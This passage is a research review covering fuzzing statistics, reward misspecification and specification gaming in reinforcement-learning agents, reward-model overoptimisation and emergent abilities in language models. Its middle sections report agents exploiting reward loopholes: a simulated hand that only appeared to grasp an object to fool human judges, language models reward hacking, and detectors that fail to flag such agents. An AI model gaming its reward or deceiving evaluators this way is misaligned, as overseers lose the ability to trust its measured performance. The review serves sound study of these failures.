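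Other systems use a language model to look for bugs by reading the code. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares one of these, BigSleep, with a specialised fuzzer called Fuzzilli. Google runs both on V8, the part of Chrome that executes JavaScript. Between April and September 2026, BigSleep filed 441 reports and Fuzzilli filed 316. Among reports classed as vulnerabilities, Fuzzilli led by 178 to 95. Many of these were duplicates or needed no action, and after Groß removed them, BigSleep led by 45 to 37.

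Only about 25% of the bugs in the final count were common to both systems. This probably understates the overlap, because a bug that one system reports may be fixed before the other finds it. In separate experiments, the overlap was roughly 60%. Either way, each system finds many vulnerabilities that the other misses, and Groß recommends using both. He could not compare their costs fairly.

### Language models as a source of oracles

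V8 suits fuzzing well because many of its serious bugs cause crashes. To find bugs that produce a wrong result instead, someone has to specify what counts as right. In property-based testing, a programmer writes a rule, such as that compressing and then decompressing a file must return the original, and the computer searches for an input that breaks it. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that infers such rules from a program's code and documentation, then writes and runs the tests. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a similar system, CODE-AUGUR, in which a language model writes its assumptions into the program as checks and a fuzzer searches for inputs that violate them.

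But supplying the rule may not be enough. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports a test on bugs that break a program's implicit rules. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS, Linux* (2026), the researchers chose 21 known bugs from four open-source projects and gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each bug was fixed. In some trials the model had to work out which rule the code broke, and in others the researchers stated the rule.

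Fuzzing with the model's help found none of the 21 bugs when the model had to infer the rule, and one when it was given the rule. When the model reviewed the code, it found 11 without the rule and 20 with it. Informal proofs of correctness found 8 without the rule and 21 with it. Stating the rule helped fuzzing so little that it suggests the missing oracle was not fuzzing's only handicap. The fuzzer still had to generate an input that broke the rule, and such inputs may have been rare. The result applies to one fuzzing set-up and to a kind of bug that fuzzers handle badly, so it does not contradict the near tie on V8. The model's success cannot be only a matter of remembering published bugs, since the researchers also found previously undisclosed ones.

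A formal proof covers every possible input, so nobody has to find the one that triggers a bug. Miller and colleagues considered formal proofs too onerous for a whole set of system programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how a model proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone undetected for years. A proof still covers only the properties that someone has stated. Testing does not guarantee that a property holds for every input, and Miller and colleagues admitted that they could not estimate how many bugs remained in a given program. Other researchers have since developed statistical methods for estimating what a search has yet to find.

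## Estimating what a search has not yet found

A tester who has found no faults still has to decide when to stop. Marcel Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk was acceptable, and the company told him the decision rested mostly on experience.

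Some computer scientists have doubted that anything better is possible. Rushby argued in 1992 that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour varies smoothly, whereas software can behave quite differently on two nearly identical inputs. Böhme replies that newer statistical methods don't require smoothness. They do require tests drawn at random by a process that stays the same.

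### No faults in n tests

Suppose the tests are independent and each has the same chance p of revealing a fault. The chance that n tests all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If pn equals 3, this is about 5%. So if n tests reveal nothing, a tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a million tests without a fault, the upper limit on p is about three in a million.

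The rule puts an upper limit on how often random tests would reveal a fault, and a program could stay below that limit while containing many faults that are each very unlikely to show up. The rule also offers little protection against an attacker, who does not choose inputs at random.

An older formula, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance that the next test reveals a fault at 1/(n + 2) after n tests without one. It comes from the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Both formulas use only the number of tests, so they give the same answer whether the program kept repeating five familiar behaviours or was still doing something new every few minutes.

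### Behaviours as species

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) uses this extra information by borrowing methods from ecology. Ecologists cannot catch every insect in a rainforest, so they collect a sample, sort it into species and estimate how many species they missed. Böhme treats each test input as a captured insect and the kind of behaviour it triggers as its species. The tester decides what counts as a kind of behaviour, such as following a particular path through the code or crashing at a particular place.

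Software testers can collect far larger samples than ecologists. In one rainforest survey, 102 researchers spent 66 person-years sampling 129,494 insects and other arthropods, whereas a fuzzer can run a million tests in a few minutes.

The framework's most important quantity is the discovery probability U, the chance that the next test shows a kind of behaviour not yet seen. The Good-Turing estimate is

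U ≈ f₁/n

where n is the number of tests and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited Turing with developing it during the Second World War, while breaking the Enigma codes.

If 40 kinds have each appeared exactly once in a million tests, then U, the chance that the next test shows a new kind, is about 40/1,000,000, or 0.00004. The tester can expect about one new kind per 25,000 further tests at first, and longer waits later, because each discovery leaves fewer kinds to find.

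The formula works because one of the n tests, chosen at random, can stand in for the next test. The chosen test would have been a discovery if none of the others showed the same kind of behaviour, meaning that its kind occurred only once. There are f₁ such tests, so the chance of choosing one is f₁/n. (Strictly, this is the chance of a discovery after n − 1 tests, but with a million tests the difference is negligible.) Kinds seen thousands of times carry almost no information about unseen ones, since the fuzzer was bound to find them. The fuzzer could easily have missed the kinds it found only once, so it has probably missed others like them.

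*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound on the estimate's error that holds however common or rare the various kinds are. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than 1/n + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/n). For a million tests and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.005, more than a hundred times the estimate of 0.00004. Typical errors are probably much smaller, because the bound has to cover the worst case, but it is too loose to support an estimate this small.

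### From new behaviour to new faults

If no test has caused a crash, any crash would be a new kind of behaviour. Böhme therefore treats the discovery probability as an upper limit on the chance that the next test causes one, though a loose limit, since most new behaviour is harmless. If the million tests in the example caused no crash, the rule of three gives a limit of 0.000003, less than a tenth of the Good-Turing figure. For the chance of a crash, the rule of three gives the tighter limit whenever more than three kinds of behaviour have occurred exactly once, provided the tests are independent, although Böhme presents his framework as the more accurate way to assess the remaining risk. The advantage of the Good-Turing estimate is that it also measures how quickly a search is still finding new behaviour of any sort.

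That helps a tester decide whether to continue. Böhme ran a fuzzer on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads JPEG images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had taken 447 paths exactly once, which implied a new path about every minute and a half. The fuzzer's display showed only that the last new path had appeared 18 minutes earlier. After 24 hours, the number of paths taken once had fallen to 95, and the expected wait for a new path had risen to 15 minutes. By chance, the fuzzer had found its latest path 31 seconds before. A tester who judged by the time since the last discovery would have been misled both times.

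A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many kinds the fuzzer could ever find. It adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already seen, where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, and the estimated total was about 6,370. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392, and the estimate had dropped to 5,408. The early estimate was about 18% above the later one, even though Chao1 is designed as a lower bound.

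### The evaluation

Böhme tested the methods on six programs from OSS-Fuzz, ranging from a small data parser to the network analyser Wireshark. He ran ten 100-hour campaigns on each program, 8.2 months of fuzzing in all. The estimated discovery probability varied about a thousandfold between programs, but the ten estimates for any one program were of the same order of magnitude. The estimates are therefore repeatable, but they could all be wrong in the same direction.

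Böhme compared the estimated number of paths with a reference value, the estimate at 100 hours. For four programs, the estimates came within 10% of that value in the first 12 hours. The other two programs took 48 hours. One of those was libxml2, which reads XML files, and 100 hours was too short to give a sound reference for it. The fuzzer had found about 7,700 paths by then and 10,800 after 800 hours.

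### When the fuzzer changes as it goes

The formulas assume that the chance of seeing each kind of behaviour stays constant throughout the campaign. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption, because each input it keeps makes related behaviour more likely. Böhme calls the resulting error adaptive bias.

In the libjpeg-turbo campaign, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 just before the six-hour mark. It then surged, and the estimated share of paths found fell steeply. A tester who had stopped at the apparent plateau would have missed more than 2,000 paths.

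Surges like this can happen when a fuzzer finds a value that lets it reach a new region of a program, such as the fixed bytes at the start of a file format. Böhme compares the problem to a survey of the world's rainforests that leaves out Madagascar and so misses the many species that live only there. He argues that adaptive bias fades with time, since a guided fuzzer that rarely finds anything new rarely changes its behaviour. This is reasonable for very long campaigns, but a tester can't tell from the counts whether another surge is coming.

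*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) proposed two types of estimator for guided fuzzers. One counts only the kinds seen once since the fuzzer last saved a new input. The other makes a separate estimate for each saved input and averages them according to how often the fuzzer chooses each one. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) tested both on eight programs. The first estimator was too low on every program, by a factor of at least 100. Estimates that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, because a tester could stop while discoveries are still easy. The second estimator was too high by a factor of about 70 on average, and Lee and Böhme's improved version by about 33.

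Lee and Böhme's improvement deals with a separate problem. A single test runs many blocks of code, so if each block counts as a kind, one test can add many kinds at once. In their illustration, the first test runs 23 blocks. Each has been seen in only one test, so the usual formula divides 23 by 1 and gives a "probability" of 23. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that run at least one block that no other test has run, and divide that by the number of tests, n, so the result can never exceed 1.

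With unguided fuzzing, the new method had a median error one-fifth that of the usual formula. In the database program SQLite, the true chance of reaching new code fell below one in a thousand after about six minutes. The new method's estimate fell below that level after seven minutes, and the usual formula's after nearly six hours. The usual formula overestimated the chance here, which is cautious but would lead to a great deal of unnecessary testing.

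Even the better estimate is a poor guide to the chance of finding a bug. Lee and Böhme checked it on four programs with bugs that a fuzzer could find within a day. Its average error was about 40 to 350 times the true chance, compared with about 120 to 3,600 times for the old formula. Both estimates were far too high, because most new code a fuzzer reaches does not reveal a bug.

### The rising price of discovery

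Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, asked how much more a tester would find with more machines. They used data from nearly 300 open-source programs and two guided fuzzers, totalling over four years of processor time. They simulated the extra machines instead of running thousands of them. To represent twice as many, they halved the recorded time of every discovery, which assumes that machines share their findings instantly and without overhead.

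With 512 machines, the fuzzer would have found the same faults in under a minute that one machine found in six hours. But in a fixed amount of time, each doubling of the machines added roughly the same number of new discoveries, or fewer. If each doubling adds one vulnerability, finding ten more takes 1,024 times as many machines.

The rarity of the remaining kinds explains this pattern. A kind that appears with probability p usually turns up after about 1/p tests, so doubling the number of tests usually reveals kinds up to twice as rare. If each twofold range of rarity contains about five kinds, every doubling finds about five more. Böhme and Falk reproduced the pattern in simulations with a few common kinds and many rare ones. The pattern does not hold if all kinds are equally likely. It also does not apply to a search for one particular fault, where doubling the number of tests roughly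 doubles the chance of success until success is nearly certain.

This partly helps defenders. Böhme and Falk imagine a company that finds five new bugs by running its fuzzer on 100 times as many machines, and then fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need 100 times more machines again to find another five. But an attacker may have a better fuzzer, and security researchers who commented on the results pointed out that a better method can reduce the resources needed for a discovery by orders of magnitude. The new faults that OSS-Fuzz found with model-written fuzz targets support this.

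The evidence is strongest for code coverage, where there are thousands of discoveries. For vulnerabilities, the evidence rests largely on a benchmark of 25 programs with one known vulnerability each, and on whether campaigns ended in a crash. The pattern can also change partway through a campaign. Three months of fuzzing libxml2 had two phases with different discovery rates, so a forecast based on the first would have been wrong about the second.

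### What has to stay fixed

All these estimates apply to one program, one fuzzer and one oracle. Changing the program can introduce behaviour that earlier tests could not have shown. A fuzzer can sample only the inputs it is able to generate, so if it never produces files above a certain size, its results are no guide to larger files. Böhme also excludes tools that deliberately take a new path with every test. With such a tool, every path would occur exactly once, and the Good-Turing estimate would stay at 1 however much of the program the tool had explored.

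A result of "zero faults" covers only the faults that the oracle recognises. For example, Böhme notes that a fuzzer might generate an input that lets a user gain forbidden privileges, but not report it. Ecologists have a similar difficulty recognising species. In one study, experts judging whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee were right only 60% of the time.

An estimate can therefore approach zero while many faults remain. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is essentially unlimited. The argument relies partly on Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. But the theorem does not show that any particular program has many faults. It is harder to answer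 Spring's other point, that what counts as a vulnerability depends on a security policy, and policies differ between organisations and change over time. Spring recommends relying on quick repairs and resilient systems, which is sensible even if the supply is large rather than unlimited.

### Uses on AI models

Researchers have applied the Good-Turing estimate to AI models, mainly to study their data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses it to analyse arbitrary facts. The share of training examples that occur only once is an estimate of the chance that a new example was absent from the training data. The paper extends the estimate to data in which some answers are abstentions.

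*Forking* (2026) uses the estimate to predict how often a familiar stretch of text will continue in a way it never did in training. The estimate closely matched how this rate changed with the number of times the text had appeared, but it was too low overall. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method from situations a system has never encountered to those with too few examples for reliable performance.

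These studies count training examples, continuations of text and operating conditions, but do not estimate the chance that further testing of a model would reveal a new kind of behaviour. Published forecasts of rare outputs from language models instead extrapolate from the most extreme values in a sample.

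## Game-playing agents and other learned search, 2016 to 2022

Between 2016 and 2022, several well-documented surprises came from reinforcement learning, which researchers used to train neural networks to play games and run simulated systems. It was hard to work out why these networks behaved as they did. Thompson could hold each of the 100 cells in his evolved circuit constant and see what changed, but a network that the AI company OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek had 1.6 million adjustable numbers. Researchers studied the trained systems, or agents, mostly by observing and measuring their behaviour.

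### The boat race

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. As OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains, the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit the same three targets every time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

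The targets, like Layzell's reward for noise, are intermediate rewards, which guide a search towards a goal it would rarely reach by chance. Krakovna and colleagues note that intermediate rewards can change which behaviour earns the most overall, unless they are "potential-based". Potential-based rewards depend on a measure of progress, and an agent that drives in a circle back to its starting point loses whatever it gained.

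OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling, but agents can also exploit human feedback. Krakovna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which people judged whether a simulated hand was grasping an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grip objects and lock them in place. Each game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96.

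After that, hiders received +1 at each step if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, while seekers received the opposite. Agents also received −10 for going too far outside the arena, but nothing for using boxes or ramps.

The two teams learned by playing each other, so each team's new strategy gave the other a new problem to solve. Six strategies appeared in turn. The first five counts below come from Baker and colleagues, and the last comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

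| Total episodes | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Use a ramp to jump into the shelter |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter |
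| About 458 million | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building the shelter |

Baker and colleagues had expected locking the ramps to be the last strategy, because it seemed to remove the seekers' only tool. Box surfing worked because the simulator let agents move themselves whether or not they were on the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and gripped it moved the box too. In a post about the experiment, OpenAI wrote that the agents had found strategies that "we did not know our environment supported".

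After the hiders learned to lock the ramps, no new strategy appeared for about 270 million episodes, more than twice as long as all the training up to that point. Anyone who stopped training during this plateau would have wrongly concluded that the agents had found every strategy the arena allowed. The plateau in the libjpeg-turbo campaign could have led to the same mistake.

The reward was an unreliable sign of new skills. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to prevent box surfing, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box. Baker and colleagues also tracked how much the agents moved and locked objects, but warn that such measures will be difficult and costly to design for larger environments.

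The number of strategies that appeared depended heavily on the set-up. With randomly placed walls, the agents went through all six stages. Without walls they reached four at most, and in the simplest version only two. Agents trained on smaller batches of play did not learn to lock the ramps within the episodes allowed. A smaller trial run could therefore have missed the later strategies.

In another version, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. The hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers were still unable to move, and trapped them there with boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, and call this strategy "completely surprising to us".

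The agents' skills were narrower than their play suggests. Baker and colleagues trained them further on five new tasks in the same simulator, and on some the agents did better than networks starting from scratch. But they were slightly slower than those networks at learning to build a shelter around a cylinder, even though they had built many shelters in the game. A skill that a search produces for one task may not transfer easily, even to a very similar task.

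### Krakovna's list

The boat race is on a public list of specification gaming examples that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published in April 2018. The list started with 30 examples, and two years later Krakovna and colleagues put the total at around 60. Anyone can submit a case, but Krakovna leaves out results that are merely surprising.

The list shows that this happens in many kinds of task. It also weakens the reply that a designer should simply have closed the loophole, because that is harder to believe about 60 cases than about one. But like the collection by Lehman and colleagues, it cannot show how often the problem occurs. Its growth also does not show that the problem is getting worse, because the growth depends on how many people know about the list and send in examples.

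### Sudden changes in more capable agents

Forecasters need to know how behaviour changes as agents become more capable. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this by training agents on deliberately flawed rewards. They also scored each agent on a "true" reward, which represented what the designers wanted and was not used in training.

They built nine flawed rewards in four environments. In the first, the agent controlled a few cars among simulated human drivers. In the others, it set social-distancing rules during an epidemic, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, or flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. Some flawed rewards gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others measured the wrong thing, or measured the right thing in only part of the environment.

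Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. Larger networks usually scored higher on the flawed reward. For five of the nine flawed rewards, the true reward fell as the network grew, and for four of those five it fell abruptly at a particular size. Three of the abrupt falls were in the traffic environment and one in the epidemic environment.

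In one traffic task, cars joined a motorway from a slip road. The true reward favoured short journeys, but the flawed one measured average speed. Smaller networks let their cars join, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped their cars on the slip road, so the passengers in them never arrived. This raised the average speed because the cars already on the motorway, which were more numerous, could drive faster.

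Pan and colleagues also varied three other factors, each in one environment. With longer training in Riverraid, both rewards rose at first, but the true reward eventually fell. More precise control of the cars also lowered the true reward, and more testing for infection in the epidemic lowered it slightly.

Checking beforehand that the flawed reward agrees with the true one does not rule out such results. The two were strongly correlated in most of the cases Pan and colleagues checked, yet some agents still did badly on the true reward. The researchers found little warning before the abrupt changes and concluded that "trend extrapolation alone is not enough" to ensure safety.

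The researchers chose the flaws, so four in nine is not an estimate of how often abrupt changes occur. They also chose what counted as the true reward, and some of those choices are debatable. For diabetes, the flawed reward was based on the patient's health risk and the true one on the cost of treatment, so many patients would prefer the agent trained on the flawed reward. But stopping the cars is hard to defend on any view, and this case alone shows that a small increase in capability can produce completely different behaviour.

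### Trying to detect the change

Pan and colleagues then tested whether a detector could flag problematic agents without seeing the true reward. Each detector measured how differently an unknown agent and a trusted one acted in the same situations. The trusted agent was small to medium in size and behaved acceptably.

Each detector's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen problematic agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Across three detectors and five tasks, the same detector had the highest score, 89% on a traffic bottleneck, and the lowest, 45% on the epidemic. Another scored 88% on the epidemic but 57% on one of the motorway tasks. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and a user would not know in advance which detector to trust. These figures are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 agents.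 The detectors also work only on agents that have already been trained, so they might catch an abrupt change but could not forecast it.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reproduced reward hacking in the traffic, epidemic and diabetes simulations, and their work suggests why comparing an agent's actions with those of a trusted controller can fail. An agent that always gives slightly less insulin than the controller looks almost identical at each step, but over time the patient's blood sugar moves far outside the healthy range. They recommend instead comparing the situations that the two reach.

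In Laidlaw and colleagues' version of the diabetes task, the true reward was the patient's health. A trusted controller scored −72,600, and an agent trained on a flawed reward scored −599,000. When they penalised unusual actions during training, the agent did no better than the trusted controller. When they penalised unusual combinations of situation and action, the agent scored −47,600, close to the −43,400 of an agent trained on the true reward.

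They also proved a limit on how misleading a measured gain can be. Let r be the correlation between the flawed and true rewards under the trusted controller, G the new agent's gain on the flawed reward, and D a measure of how far its situations and actions differ from the controller's (the chi-squared divergence). With gains in standard deviations, the gain on the true reward is at least

(G − √((1 − r²)D)) / r

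provided the new agent never does anything that the controller never does. If r is 0.8, a measured gain guarantees a real one only if it is larger than 0.6√D. An agent that behaves very differently from the controller therefore needs a very large measured gain before its score guarantees any improvement.

### Smooth changes

Over-optimisation can also be gradual. Developers often train language models against a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers against a small one and checked them with the large one.

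The large model's score rose at first, then fell as optimisation continued. When the search consisted of generating n answers and keeping the one that the small model rated highest, the large model's score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers differ from the language model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), so a developer who knows the constants can tell when to stop. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. That is a real success, though a smaller extrapolation than it sounds, because d rose only from about 2.4 to 3.2.

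They also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one did not exploit the reward model more, and its score peaked at almost the same d. This differs from Pan and colleagues' results, perhaps because the language models gave single answers. An agent that acts repeatedly can reach a very different situation by changing one decision, such as whether to join the motorway.

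*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) supports the smooth pattern. As the number of human-style comparisons used to train the reward model rose from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

Later studies of reward hacking by language models report different effects of capability. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a size threshold for reward hacking in one environment, while *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding models did it less, though all of them still did it to some extent.

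Researchers have also begun to predict when in training a model will start to exploit a loophole frequently. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) fitted a simulator to ten training runs of a small model. They then predicted the step at which a larger model would exploit a loophole in at least half of its attempts, under each of eight training plans. The typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for predictions based on five real runs of the same plan. How often a model exploited the loophole before training did not determine when it reached that point. The method covers only loopholes that researchers already know about and can detect, and Deng and colleagues tested it on only two.

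### The drug-discovery program

Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that a program that had been working as intended to find safe drugs proposed dangerous molecules after they reversed its penalty for toxicity. A tool needs some way of recognising harm to avoid it, and a user with a different objective can use that same ability to seek harm out.

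## Abilities that appear suddenly in language models, and attempts to predict them

Pan and colleagues found that simulated agents could change their behaviour abruptly as their networks grew. Language models raise a similar problem. Developers can forecast a bigger model's average performance quite accurately, but they often can't tell which new skills it will have.

### What scaling laws predict

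A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in a text, it gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 on a token, and 90% gives 0.11, so a lower loss means better prediction. Pretraining, the first stage of training, is a search for low loss on a very large collection of text.

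Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of text and the amount of computation. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the formula

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited N and D, because text is never perfectly predictable. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Multiplying both by ten takes about a hundred times as much computation and lowers the loss only to 1.81.

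OpenAI used such formulas to predict GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation, according to the company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on part of a coding test. Other results were harder to predict. In one task, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise when someone made it, whatever the outcome. Earlier models had done worse at this as they got larger, but GPT-4 was almost always right.

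A language model can learn a new skill with almost no change in its average loss. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 1% to 99%. The loss on those tokens falls by about 4.6, but the average loss falls by less than 0.0005. A forecaster could predict the average loss very precisely and still not know that the model had learned to add.

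### The case for sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples of emergent abilities in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They defined an ability as emergent if nobody could have predicted it simply by extrapolating from smaller models' results.

OpenAI's GPT-3 models got almost nothing right on a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters, and accuracy then rose steeply. For three-digit addition alone, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that the model with 13 billion parameters was right less than 10% of the time, and the one with 175 billion 80% of the time. Google's LaMDA models did not begin to succeed on the arithmetic test until they had 68 billion parameters, so a size threshold found in one family of models may not apply to another.

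Repeated failures can also lead experts to the wrong explanation. In another task, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, later beat chance with 540 billion parameters.

### All-or-nothing scoring

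Wei and colleagues had already noticed that a test which gives credit only for a perfect answer can hide gradual progress. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) developed this point into an objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*

Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p¹⁰.

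| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

As the model improves, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. But the share of perfect answers stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply, although nothing abrupt has happened inside the model. A small test makes the change look more sudden. If the model gets 0.1% of answers right, a tester needs about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer, and the model will usually score zero on a test with 100 questions.

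Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted the edits needed to correct each answer instead of the share of perfect answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they tested the models on more questions, they found that even the small ones did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, they found that more than 92% of the abilities reported as emergent appeared under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing. They also made image-processing networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a suitable metric.

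They did not rule out sudden abilities, and the dispute has continued. Kendiukhov (2025) notes in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* that other researchers found sharp jumps even with continuous metrics.

A metric that changes smoothly also does not always give a good forecast of the score people care about. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* A model may give the right option more and more probability and still choose a wrong one, because the wrong option has gained probability too. Predicting a model's accuracy therefore also requires predicting the probabilities it will give the wrong options.

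### When every step has to succeed

Jason Wei replied in a 2023 blog post that all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, because someone who asks for 15 + 23 has little use for an answer that is only close to 38.

Harmful tasks often require every step to succeed. Breaking into a computer network, for example, may take many steps, and an intruder who completes all but one may gain nothing. If a task has 50 steps and allows no second chances, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of finishing from 0.5% to 61%. This jump appears because the metric counts only completed tasks, but the danger jumps too, since the harm depends on completing the task.

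Real tasks often allow second chances. A system may notice a mistake and correct it, or a malicious user may run the task again. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. A score near zero on a small test is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless.

Schaeffer and colleagues' work gives forecasters some hope, because partial progress may be visible before the jump, but they have to find the right thing to measure. In arithmetic, the digits of the answer are an obvious choice. It is much less obvious what to count for a skill such as the hacking ability that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed in 2026. Someone predicting what a fuzzer will find has much the same problem, because they need to know which intermediate steps earn credit.

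### Thresholds in loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and tested them repeatedly during training. Models with the same loss did about equally well, regardless of size.

On some tests, such as trivia questions, performance rose steadily as the loss fell. On others, including school mathematics problems and a broad set of exam questions, it stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to rise. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues used continuous metrics for the exam questions, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot fully explain it.

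Kendiukhov considers loss a more fundamental predictor of ability than size, and Du and colleagues' results support this. But loss depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, so a threshold of 2.2 in one set of models can't be applied to a model trained on different data. Researchers also found the threshold by observing models that crossed it, which does not help predict a skill that no model has yet shown.

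### Bringing an ability forward

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict an ability while the available models still performed at chance. They fine-tuned models, which means training them further on examples of a particular task, and found that these models begin to succeed at a smaller scale than models that see only a few examples in the prompt. The difference in scale depends on the number of fine-tuning examples.

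The researchers therefore fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data, recorded where the jump came for each amount, and fitted a curve to estimate where it would come without fine-tuning. They tried this on four standard tests that larger public models could already do, so they could check their forecasts. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability.

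A factor of four in compute is small compared with the factor of 10,000 over which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss. The method also needs training examples, so the forecaster must already know which ability to look for. For a dangerous capability, good examples may be scarce, and making them could be risky.

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead measured success rates too low to show up on an ordinary test. They had small models answer each question repeatedly until an answer was correct. Before training a 2.4-billion-parameter model, they used these rates to predict its performance on a coding test, with an error of 0.05%. Coding suits this approach because a computer can check huge numbers of answers by running them. It would be hard to check thousands of failed attempts at a complicated real-world task.

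### Precursors inside the model

Other researchers look for structures inside a model that form before an ability appears. The best-studied ability is continuing a pattern from earlier in the same text. If "Ada Lovelace" has occurred once, for example, a model with this ability will predict "Lovelace" after the next "Ada".

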